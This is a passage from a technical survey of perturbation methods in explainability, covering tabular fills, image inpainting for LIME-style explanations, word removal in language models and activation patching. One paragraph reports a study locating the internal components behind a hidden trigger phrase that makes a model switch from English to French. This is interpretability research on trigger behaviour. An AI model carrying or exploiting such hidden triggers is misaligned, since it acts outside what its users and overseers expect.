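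Like the earlier error comparisons, these scores can't settle the dispute over the fill, because they measure closeness to the conditional average.

### The case for and against realistic perturbations

The main argument for realistic perturbations is that training does not constrain a model's output on unrealistic records, an objection Frye and colleagues raised against the independent fill. An explanation built on such outputs can credit a feature that makes no difference to any real applicant.

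But realistic perturbations make it harder to tell related features apart. If age determines life stage in every perturbation, no number of samples can show which of the two fields the model uses. Strong correlations cause a milder version of the same problem. When a linear surrogate has two features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\,(1-\rho^2)},$$

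where $n$ is the number of perturbations, assuming that the surrogate's errors behave like random noise. At a correlation of 0.95, keeping the features correlated requires about ten times as many perturbations as independent noise for the same precision. At 0.998, the correlation between radius and perimeter in the tumour data, it requires about 250 times as many. Independent noise thus produces the most unusual inputs for exactly those features that realistic perturbations have the most trouble separating.

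In Burger's results, the shuffled samples had an error of about 0.034 at the person's own record, compared with 0.043 for intact records, even though shuffling broke the links between features. The results therefore don't show that more realistic perturbations always give a more faithful surrogate. The shuffled samples were only mildly unrealistic, though, because they still came from similar people. A test may also need unusual inputs, for example when a developer wants to know how a model reacts to data-entry errors.

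People don't necessarily find an explanation more useful when its perturbations are more realistic. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features, using the same models, data and display for each. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. The fill that draws every absent feature separately, ignoring all correlations, received the best ratings for clarity. The odds that a participant called its explanations clear were 1.52 times the average. With the conditional fill, the odds of greater confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation, but none of the eight fills made decisions more accurate.

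Clarity is not evidence that an explanation is correct. Some of the difference in ratings could also come from the quality of the approximation, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues saved time by training a network to approximate each type of Shapley value. The approximation's top feature was correct about 82 percent of the time for the fill with the clearest explanations, but only 63 percent for the conditional fill.

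There is more reason to exclude impossible values than rare combinations. An applicant learns nothing from the model's response to a negative capital gain, and a simple check can remove such inputs. A high balance with low utilisation may be rare in the bank's files, but an applicant with a large enough credit limit could have both. The model's response to that combination helps show which it relies on, balance or utilisation.

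## Controlled comparisons on images

Anyone explaining an image classifier has to choose how to divide the photograph into regions and what to paint over each one. A table is already divided into columns, and other records can supply values for an empty field. Researchers have varied both the regions and the replacements while keeping the classifier and the photograph the same.

### Constant colour, noise and blur

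Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, studied three simple fills. A mask gives each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$, which is 1 to keep the pixel and 0 to remove it. In a common notation, the new value of the pixel is

$$\tilde x(u)=\begin{cases} m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,\mu & \text{(constant)}\\ m(u)\,x(u)+(1-m(u))\,\eta(u) & \text{(noise)}\\ \int g_{\sigma_0(1-m(u))}(v-u)\,x(v)\,dv & \text{(blur)}\end{cases}$$

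Here $\mu$ is an average colour and $\eta(u)$ is a separate random draw for each pixel. The blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a normal curve $g$ whose width rises to $\sigma_0=10$ as the mask value falls to 0.

Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest mask that would lower the classifier's score. In one photograph, with the constant fill, the mask added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted, so the score fell because of the added shapes. Constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used blur by default and forced the mask to be smooth.

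Blur has the opposite fault of leaving too much information in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, traced the outlines of birds in 1,000 photographs and filled them in four ways. A classifier named the right kind of bird in 92.3 percent of the intact photographs, 26.4 percent after blurring, 13.3 percent after greying out, 8.9 percent after a generative model filled the outline with background, and 4.4 percent after random noise filled it. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire picture left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among the 1,000 classes.

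These percentages don't rank the fills by quality. Noise has the lowest percentage, but the bird's silhouette stays visible. The classifier may fail because the noise disrupts its processing rather than because the evidence is gone.

Grey can disrupt a classifier in the same way. In a photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 of LIME's grey perturbations, made from 200 photographs. The classifier's top label for about a fifth of them was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or a type of mushroom, whatever the original photograph showed.

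The fill colour itself can be evidence for a class. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (*POMELO*, 2026) explained a classifier that recognises hair colour in celebrity portraits, and found that filling regions with black pushed its predictions towards "black hair".

### Generated fills

An inpainter is a neural network that fills a gap in a picture with content suited to the rest. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, justify its use with an average over everything that could plausibly have been in the gap:

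$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c\mid x_r,x_{\setminus r})\bigr],$$

where $c$ is the class, $x_r$ is the removed region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image. This is the conditional fill from the dispute over Shapley values, applied to pixels. Nobody knows the true distribution of missing pixels, so a generator has to stand in for it.

Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's prediction when the generator paints everything else. Chang and colleagues ran it with six fills on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, and scored the results in two ways. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted region fails to overlap sufficiently with a box that a person drew around the object. The saliency score is

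$$s=\log\max(a,\,0.05)-\log p,$$

where $a$ is the box's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the class when it sees only the contents of the box, enlarged. Lower is better on both measures.

| Fill used by FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
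| Generator: variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generator: contextual attention network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The contextual attention network, the strongest generator, had the best saliency score but the worst localisation error, while an average of nearby pixels had the best localisation. Chang and colleagues answer that a small region with enough evidence for the class need not fill the large box a person draws. That is reasonable, but it leaves only the saliency score as support for the generator.

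Agarwal and Nguyen criticise FIDO for often keeping the object and having the inpainter invent the surroundings, a task it was not trained for. In photographs of birds, the inpainter pasted feathers and beaks into the background. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used it only to remove things. Their version of LIME, called LIME-G, fills superpixels with inpainted content instead of grey and is otherwise the same as LIME.

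The gains in accuracy were modest. Localisation error fell from 28.1 to 26.6 percent for LIME and from 41.9 to 39.0 percent for sliding-square occlusion, and LIME-G's saliency score was about the same as LIME's. The inpainter did reduce false alarms. When a large sliding square lay entirely outside the object's bounding box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average with a grey fill and 0.04 with an inpainted one.

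### The band-aid and the rose hips

*Inpainting Insights* repeated this comparison with a newer inpainter. It began with a photograph of a band-aid. LIME, with its default fill, did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel, although the classifier's gradient suggested that the band-aid influenced the prediction.

The band-aid did not rank first with any of the eight fixed colours the study tried: the superpixel's own mean colour, the mean of the whole image, the mean of the neighbouring superpixels, black, and four medians taken from the image border, the neighbours or all the superpixels. A fixed colour can fail when it resembles the region it replaces, or when the region's outline reveals what was there. This is a single photograph, chosen because LIME failed on it, so it shows that such failures exist but not that they are common.

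The study's own method, LILI (leveraging inpainting for local interpretability), did rank the band-aid first. It fills the removed superpixels with LaMa, an inpainter that uses information from the whole image and is fast enough to produce the roughly 1,000 perturbations LIME needs.

A good inpainter creates a new problem because it can rebuild the object it was supposed to remove. In a photograph of three rose hips, the superpixels did not quite reach the edges of the fruit, and LaMa used the thin rims left around the gap to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the fruit appeared not to matter.

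LILI therefore widens the mask by also removing every pixel in a small square around each point of the superpixel's contour. In an example with the mask widened by 8 pixels, the object disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. But neighbouring masks now overlap, so removing one superpixel also removes a strip of the next.

### Realism, saliency and stability

*Inpainting Insights* measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This takes the activations in a late layer of an image network, fits a normal distribution to those of real images and another to those of perturbed images, and computes

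$$\text{FID}=\|\mu-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\bigl(\Sigma+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for perturbed ones. The test used 10,000 real images and five perturbations of each. For stability, the study explained 100 photographs ten times each with the superpixels held fixed, and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, over the ten superpixels with the largest average attributions. The table gives the results for saliency, stability and time with masks widened by 5 pixels for both inpainters.

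| Method | Fill | FID (lower is more realistic) | Mean saliency score (lower is better) | Kendall's W | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Superpixel's mean colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | Older inpainter, DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.647 | 0.723 | 9.0 |
| LILI | Newer inpainter, LaMa | 6.7 | −1.733 | 0.852 | 12.4 |

By FID, DeepFill's images were further from real photographs than images with patches of mean colour, so a generated fill is not always more realistic than a flat colour. LaMa's images were much closer, but FID does not measure whether the object has been removed. If the inpainter painted a rose hip back in, it would look natural and improve the score.

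The most stable method, ordinary LIME, had the worst saliency score. The best score, −1.816, came from LILI with masks widened by 3 pixels. If the 0.05 floor is ignored, this corresponds to a typical ratio of box area to class probability of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for LIME. The advantage is small relative to the variation between photographs, since the middle half of LILI's scores spans 1.07. It also depends on mask width, because with masks widened by 8 pixels, LIME-G scored better than LILI (−1.744 against −1.692).

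*Inpainting Insights* suggests two reasons why inpainting lowers stability. LIME always fills a given superpixel with the same flat colour, but an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. Removing one superpixel can also affect its neighbours, because the masks are widened. Both effects make the model's output harder to describe as a sum of separate contributions, and a linear surrogate that fits poorly varies more between runs. More perturbations should reduce the disagreement, although an explanation already takes almost three times as long with LILI as with LIME.

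Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite about LIME-G. They ran each method with five random seeds and 500 perturbations on 1,000 photographs. With 50 superpixels, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.573 for LIME and 0.667 for LIME-G. With 150 superpixels, it was 0.155 and 0.379. They attribute LIME's lower stability to half-grey photographs, which often get a probability near zero whichever superpixels are missing, so the surrogate has almost nothing to fit. LIME was more stable than LIME-G mainly on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

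The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two studies compared LIME-G with different versions of LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the superpixels, while *Inpainting Insights* filled each one with its own mean colour, which changes the photograph less. Consistent with this, Ademi and colleagues found that mean colour gave the most stable explanations of the seven fills they tested, followed by blur, and that black gave the least stable. But they measured stability by Euclidean distance, which is also small when the attributions are small, as they would be for a fill that barely changes the picture. The studies also differed in their classifiers, numbers of perturbations and measures of agreement, so the fill may not explain the whole conflict.

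Ademi and colleagues also measured how far portraits with each kind of perturbation were from the training portraits. Unaltered portraits scored 413. The three generative fills scored between 398 and 418, mean colour 423, blur 496, grey 611 and black 717. Portraits with black patches were further from the training data than CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, which scored 640. Mean colour probably did well because the portraits were only 64 by 64 pixels, and a flat patch changes little in such a small region.

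### Where one region ends

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the regions as well as the fill in *SAM* (short for "sensitivity of attribution methods"), using 1,735 photographs and four classifiers.

For occlusion, the right size for the square depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance. Bansal and colleagues put a tennis ball on a blank background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced an empty heat map, because too much of the ball stayed visible for the probability to fall. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

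Changing the size of the square by even one pixel affected some measures. For the two ordinary classifiers, the heat maps stayed similar, with scores of 0.92 and 0.96 on an index that equals 1 for identical images. But the localisation result for a photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.09 for one classifier and 0.12 for the other. That result is either a hit or a miss, so a slight change in a heat map can turn one into the other.

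LIME was sensitive to its random seed. For the same two classifiers, heat maps made with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.59. Bansal and colleagues measured the heat maps' accuracy with the insertion score, which is how quickly the class probability recovers as the highlighted pixels are added back to an empty image. Across the whole dataset, changing the number of superpixels made the average score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

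That ratio overstates the difference for a single photograph. Errors from the seed largely cancel in an average over 1,735 photographs, shrinking by a factor of about $\sqrt{1735}\approx42$ if they are independent. Changing the regions alters the target quantity, so its effect cancels much less. For one photograph, the figures therefore imply only that the number of superpixels matters at least three times as much as the seed.

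*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* varied only the regions, keeping the fill black and the kernel width fixed. Its model sorts scanned pages into 16 types, and the study explained predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the model often confuses. Two of the methods for dividing the page, Quickshift and SLIC, produce the superpixels that are standard for photographs. The others used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a regular grid, or both. The table shows a selection.

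| Regions | Spearman correlation between runs | Surrogate's $R^2$ | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 |
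| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

The study attributes the improvement to regions that match the structure of a document, but its stability figures suggest that the number of regions matters more. The most stable explanations came from sixteen plain rectangles drawn without regard to the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made explanations less stable than SLIC's. With fewer regions, the surrogate has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of perturbations.

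Text boxes clearly beat the plain grid on the insertion score and also had the best deletion score. The comparison is not quite even, because each method restores regions of a different size. Adding the whole background as one region cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, probably because most of the page stays black until that region is restored.

The choice of regions can also hide a fault in the model. Many of the scanned pages carry identification codes specific to one type of document, and earlier researchers had found that models lose accuracy when the codes are covered. In a check of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and the lowest was 71. The codes are small, so SLIC tends to merge them with the surrounding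 blank paper. This comparison covers only pages where text boxes had found the code, so it can't show how often SLIC finds one that text boxes miss.

### What a generated fill explains

A critic can object that an explanation made with a generated fill describes both the classifier and the generator. Suppose a photograph shows an object made of two regions, A and B, and the classifier responds only to A. The generator restores either region if the other is visible, but paints background if both are missing. The classifier's output is then as follows:

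| Regions removed | Flat colour that hides the region | Inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

A linear surrogate that weights the four cases equally gives A an attribution of 1 and B an attribution of 0 under the flat colour. Under the inpainter, it gives each region 0.5, even though the classifier ignores B. The same thing happened to the unused feature in the earlier example of two correlated columns.

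Ademi and colleagues accept this consequence. Their method, POMELO, uses a generative model to alter the whole portrait at once, then fits a surrogate to how much each region changed. They write that it "explains the model and the underlying data distribution together". If every blond celebrity in the training data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. They regard this as useful for finding accidental correlations in the data, though it is less useful for determining whether the classifier uses the eyes.

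A study of wildlife surveys shows how hard it can be to separate the two models in practice. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They edited 44 photographs with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the photographs. When they placed the original seals on 15 new backgrounds, including offices and deserts, it lost its detections in only 6.4 percent of the 660 composites. These results are good evidence that the detector responds to the seals and not to the scenery.

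Replacing the seals with boats gave a less clear result. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a convincing boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that the detector confuses boats' outlines and textures with those of seals. But the generator might also have given its boats seal-like shapes, because it was filling a seal-shaped gap. Two boats that looked alike could get opposite results, and every edit used the same random seed. Testing the detector on photographs of real boats would help distinguish these explanations.

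The reply to the critic is that a fixed fill has the same problem in another form. An explanation made with grey patches describes how the classifier reacts to grey patches, and the freight car shows how little that may have to do with the object. With a generator, the error at least has a limit that better modelling can reduce. If the classifier's output $f$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_G[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]\bigr|\le \text{TV}(G,p),$$

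where $G$ is the generator's distribution of fills, $p$ is the true one, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of fills. A perfect generator would have an error of zero. A grey square is a single fill that almost never occurs in reality, so its distance is close to 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Chang and colleagues make the related point that their explanations can only be as good as the generator, and should improve as generators do.

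The reply works only for a user who wants the average over plausible contents. In the example above, even a perfect generator would split the credit between A and B if the two regions always occur together. LaMa also produces only one fill for each mask, so LILI approximates the average only roughly. A user can check for the generator's influence by repeating the explanation with a second inpainter and by checking whether the object is gone in some of the filled images.

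## Noise, masks and replaced words in language models

Deleting a word shortens a sentence and moves every later word forward, whereas painting over part of a photograph leaves its size unchanged. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each position then draws information from other positions through a mechanism called attention, and the model predicts the next token. An explainer can test a word's effect by changing the text, the embeddings or the attention, but each of these changes also alters something other than that word.

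### Ways to remove a word

Suppose an explainer wants to remove "not" from the sentence "The film was not good".

| Method | What the model receives | What changes besides the word |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was good" | The text is shorter and later words move forward |
| Mask token | A marker for a blank in place of "not" | The marker may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Padding or end token | A control token in place of "not" | The control token has its own function, such as marking the end of a text |
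| Zeroed embedding | A list of zeros in place of "not" | No real word has this embedding |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no position can draw on "not" | The remaining words receive more attention |
| Replacement | "The film was very good" | The new word has its own meaning |

Deletion usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, but here it leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in the model's output then measures the effect of reversing the claim rather than omitting information.

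Some language models, such as BERT, are trained to fill in masked words, so their training data includes the mask token. Models that generate text one token at a time usually aren't trained this way. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use a mask token with generative models, and write that it removes a word's meaning without creating off-distribution artifacts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that masking makes generative models produce degenerate output, and they use deletion and replacement instead.

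Padding tokens bring short texts up to a common length, and an end token marks where a text stops. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, replace all the prompt tokens they want to explain with end tokens, keep the model's original response fixed, and calculate

$$\Delta F=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_0),$$

where $y$ is the response, $x$ is the prompt and $x_0$ is the prompt with end tokens. They then divide $\Delta F$ among the replaced tokens. A positive attribution means that a token supports the response compared with an end token in the same place, so another filler would give a different total to divide.

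*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids end tokens because they can act as attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention regardless of the text. Its main benchmark sets embeddings to zero, and a second version uses padding tokens. The padding version doesn't avoid the problem for Qwen models, because they use the same token for padding and for the end of text. On both Qwen and LLaMA models, the paper's new attribution methods ranked the same relative to older ones whether the benchmark used zeros or padding.

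*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention blocking because it leaves the text and all positions unchanged. But a model's attention weights add up to one, so blocking one word increases the weights of others. If the block starts only after the model has read the prompt, later words may already carry information from the blocked one.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the position. Their attribution is

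$$A=\log\frac{p(r\mid s)}{\sum_w q(w)\,p(r\mid s_w)},$$

where $r$ is the response, $s$ is the prompt, and $s_w$ is the prompt with token $w$ in the chosen position. The weight $q(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the words on both sides. A generative model predicts only from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues obtain this weight with Bayes' rule:

$$q(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid\text{words before})\;p(\text{words after}\mid\text{words before},\,w).$$

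This is also a conditional fill, with the explained model supplying the distribution. It assigns low attributions to predictable words. Suppose, with invented figures, that the response has a probability of 0.9 with the original word and 0.1 with any other. If the original word has a 50 percent chance in its context, the denominator is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.59. If it has a 98 percent chance, the attribution falls to 0.02, even though changing the word would affect the response just as much.

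The method of Shilpika and colleagues depends on the unit it removes, although they describe it as parameter-free. In their tests, "Question", which the models treat as one token, received a high attribution, while "Passage", which the models split into two, received a lower one. This is probably because, when the method removes half of a split word, the other half still indicates the whole word. The method also has to query the model for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more.

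### Different fillers in the same text

Basu and Chakraborty give an example where the filler substantially changes the result. A model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. They keep only "gorgeous" and "seductive" to test whether these words account for the sentiment. Deleting the other words gives a probability of 0.72, which preserves 79 percent of the difference from the empty text. Filling the gaps with words from other texts produces "gorgeous a seductive an" and a probability of 0.61, which preserves only 39 percent. Although the filler words are real, the filled phrase is no more natural than the shortened one.

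They tested attributions for seven models on four datasets with both fillers, measuring how often the highlighted words preserved the prediction better than random words did. In 5 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, the attributions passed the threshold for doing better than random with one filler but not the other. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset of sentence pairs, the highlighted words beat random ones 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 percent.

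In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) used different fillers to compute the attributions themselves. They inserted irrelevant sentences into 500 maths problems and measured how well each method credited the relevant ones. The coverage score is the share of relevant sentences whose attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table gives the scores for three existing methods without Walker and Ewetz's own technique, which traces influence through the model's intermediate steps.

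| Method | Filler | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | End tokens | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| ReAGent | Text predicted by another model | 0.252 | 0.309 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| Context Length Probing | End tokens | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.423 |

The predicted text scored slightly higher than end tokens with every model, but the two methods that use end tokens differed much more from each other. Perturbation measures the drop in the probability of the generated tokens, while Context Length Probing measures the shift in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. On these problems, the choice of measurement therefore mattered more than the choice of filler. The first two methods have similar average scores, but they may credit different sentences in each problem.

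The gap between ReAGent and a perturbation baseline can be larger on other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-8B. When a question asked about two facts hidden among distractors, the baseline recovered 39 percent of the relevant text and ReAGent recovered 24 percent. On a set of questions that required combining facts from several passages, both scored 35 percent.

### Activation patching

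Activation patching perturbs the input to find which internal parts of a model affect its output. A typical language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The outputs of these components are called activations.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". It takes three runs:

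1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the subject, for example to "The Colosseum", and the model predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the prediction moves back towards "Paris", the restored component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and measures each one's effect as

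$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

LD is the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". An effect of 0 means restoring the component changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if the logit difference were 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect would be 2/8, or 0.25.

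A researcher can add normally distributed random numbers to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" instead of swapping the landmark. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, and the noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Adding noise does not require a second prompt. The second prompt used in a swap must have the same number of tokens as the original, because each restored activation must match a position in the corrupted prompt. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore applies patching to replaced and misspelled words, but not to prompts with dropped or inserted words.

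Averaging over more draws reduces the sampling noise in the results, but the two kinds of corruption still have different target quantities.

### Gaussian noise against related words

Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had proposed that the model retrieves facts in the MLPs of its early and middle layers while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject and restored the MLP outputs at that token, five adjacent layers at a time.

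With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was much weaker when the subject was swapped for a related one, such as another landmark. Across tests that restored different numbers of layers together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have much stronger evidence that recall happens in a narrow band of layers. On certain arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, however, swaps concentrated the effect more than noise did.

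The measured effect also depends on how many layers are restored together. With noise, restoring three, five or ten layers at once gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one.

The second comparison used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

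With effects measured by the probability of the right answer, noise and swaps each detected six of the thirteen heads in the main groups, but not the same six. Swaps found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, while noise found two. Only noise found a head that detects repeated names. Both methods missed most of the "name movers", the heads that copy a name into the answer.

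Noise also made one helpful head look harmful. On clean prompts, head 10 in the first layer helps by connecting the second "John" to the first, but in the noise experiment, restoring it appeared to make the model worse at the task.

### The off-distribution account

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise not only removes information but may also disrupt the mechanisms that the researcher wants to study, because noisy embeddings did not occur in the model's training. Critics of the independent fill and of grey patches raised the same objection, but about a model's inputs rather than its internal values.

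Zhang and Nanda offer three pieces of evidence from the name-completion task. First, the head with the wrong sign is in the first layer, where it receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Second, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. After a swap they kept this pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they divided their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Third, restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully restored the preference for the right name after a swap, with an effect of 1.04, but after noise the effect was only 0.49.

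The divided attention is weak evidence on its own. Hiding the second "John" removes the information about which name occurred twice, so it is reasonable for the model to give both names similar weight. The failed restoration is stronger evidence, because the name movers still behaved abnormally after the heads that guide them had regained their clean activations.

Some of the gap between the methods may also arise because they test different things. Noise makes the subject unreadable, so patching finds components that can bring back "Paris" when the model has little other evidence. Swapping the subject gives the model evidence for "Rome", which a restored component has to overcome.

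Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They consider it conceivable that noise could produce illusory or inflated results, but they do not claim that it does. They recommend swaps where possible, and noise when no comparable word exists or the tokens can't be aligned.

Swaps can hide harmful heads when a researcher measures probabilities. After the swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One head known to work against the right answer lowered the probability by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. Noise left the answer with a probability of 0.13, so a harmful head could lower it further. The logit difference has no lower limit, and measuring it revealed the missed head even after a swap.

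### Results on newer models

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write that noise was little used by then and that its effect depends heavily on its level. If the noise is slightly weaker than usual, the model can still recover the right answer. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses noise of the usual width, on Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses word swaps on Llama and Qwen models, such as between "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of".

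In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) also used noise to study Gaperon-8B, which had learned during training to switch from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase. They replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise and restored one component at a time. Restoring the MLP in the last layer recovered about 62 percent of the shift to French, while no attention head in the early layers recovered more than about 3 percent. When they repeated the test of the early heads with the phrase's nine tokens in random order, every head's effect was close to zero. This suggests that the heads' small effects depend on the phrase itself and not merely on its tokens.

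These results don't settle whether the gap that Zhang and Nanda found between noise and swaps persists in newer models, because switching languages is a different task from factual recall or name completion. Kulumba and colleagues also replaced the embeddings with noise instead of adding noise to them, and used a third of the usual width.

### What a pair of prompts can reveal

A swap reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation in both runs, restoring it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it misses those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require them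 equally.

Researchers can use this limitation to isolate one property at a time. They can pair "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version to find where a model represents the language, or with "The Louvre is in" to find where it represents the landmark. The table shows how small changes to the name-completion sentence also isolate single properties. The clean version mentions John and Mary, and then John again.

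| Corrupted names | Right answer | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, then Mary | John, named first | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary and John, then Mary | John, named second | The answer's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary, then Alice | Unclear | The use of the fact that a name is repeated |

Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every technique they tried found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

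A pair can also differ in more ways than the researcher intends. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, and pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with the same sentence about "ada". The count changes from one to two, but the word's meaning, length and other letters change too. A component that only identifies the word could therefore have an effect. Using many pairs that share only the change in count would help rule this out.

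*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate model components, fixes the second prompt in each pair because that prompt largely defines the task. This makes the methods comparable, but their results apply only to the differences between the chosen prompts.

Even with a suitable pair, patching can miss a component if the researcher copies activations in only one direction. If the output needs both component A and component B, copying the clean activations of just one into the corrupted run has no effect, so each looks irrelevant. Copying the corrupted activations of either one into the clean run breaks the output, which reveals that both matter. If either component is sufficient on its own, copying clean activations into the corrupted run reveals both, but corrupting only one in the clean run has no effect because the other compensates. Occlusion fails for the same reason when a missed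 payment appears twice in a credit file.

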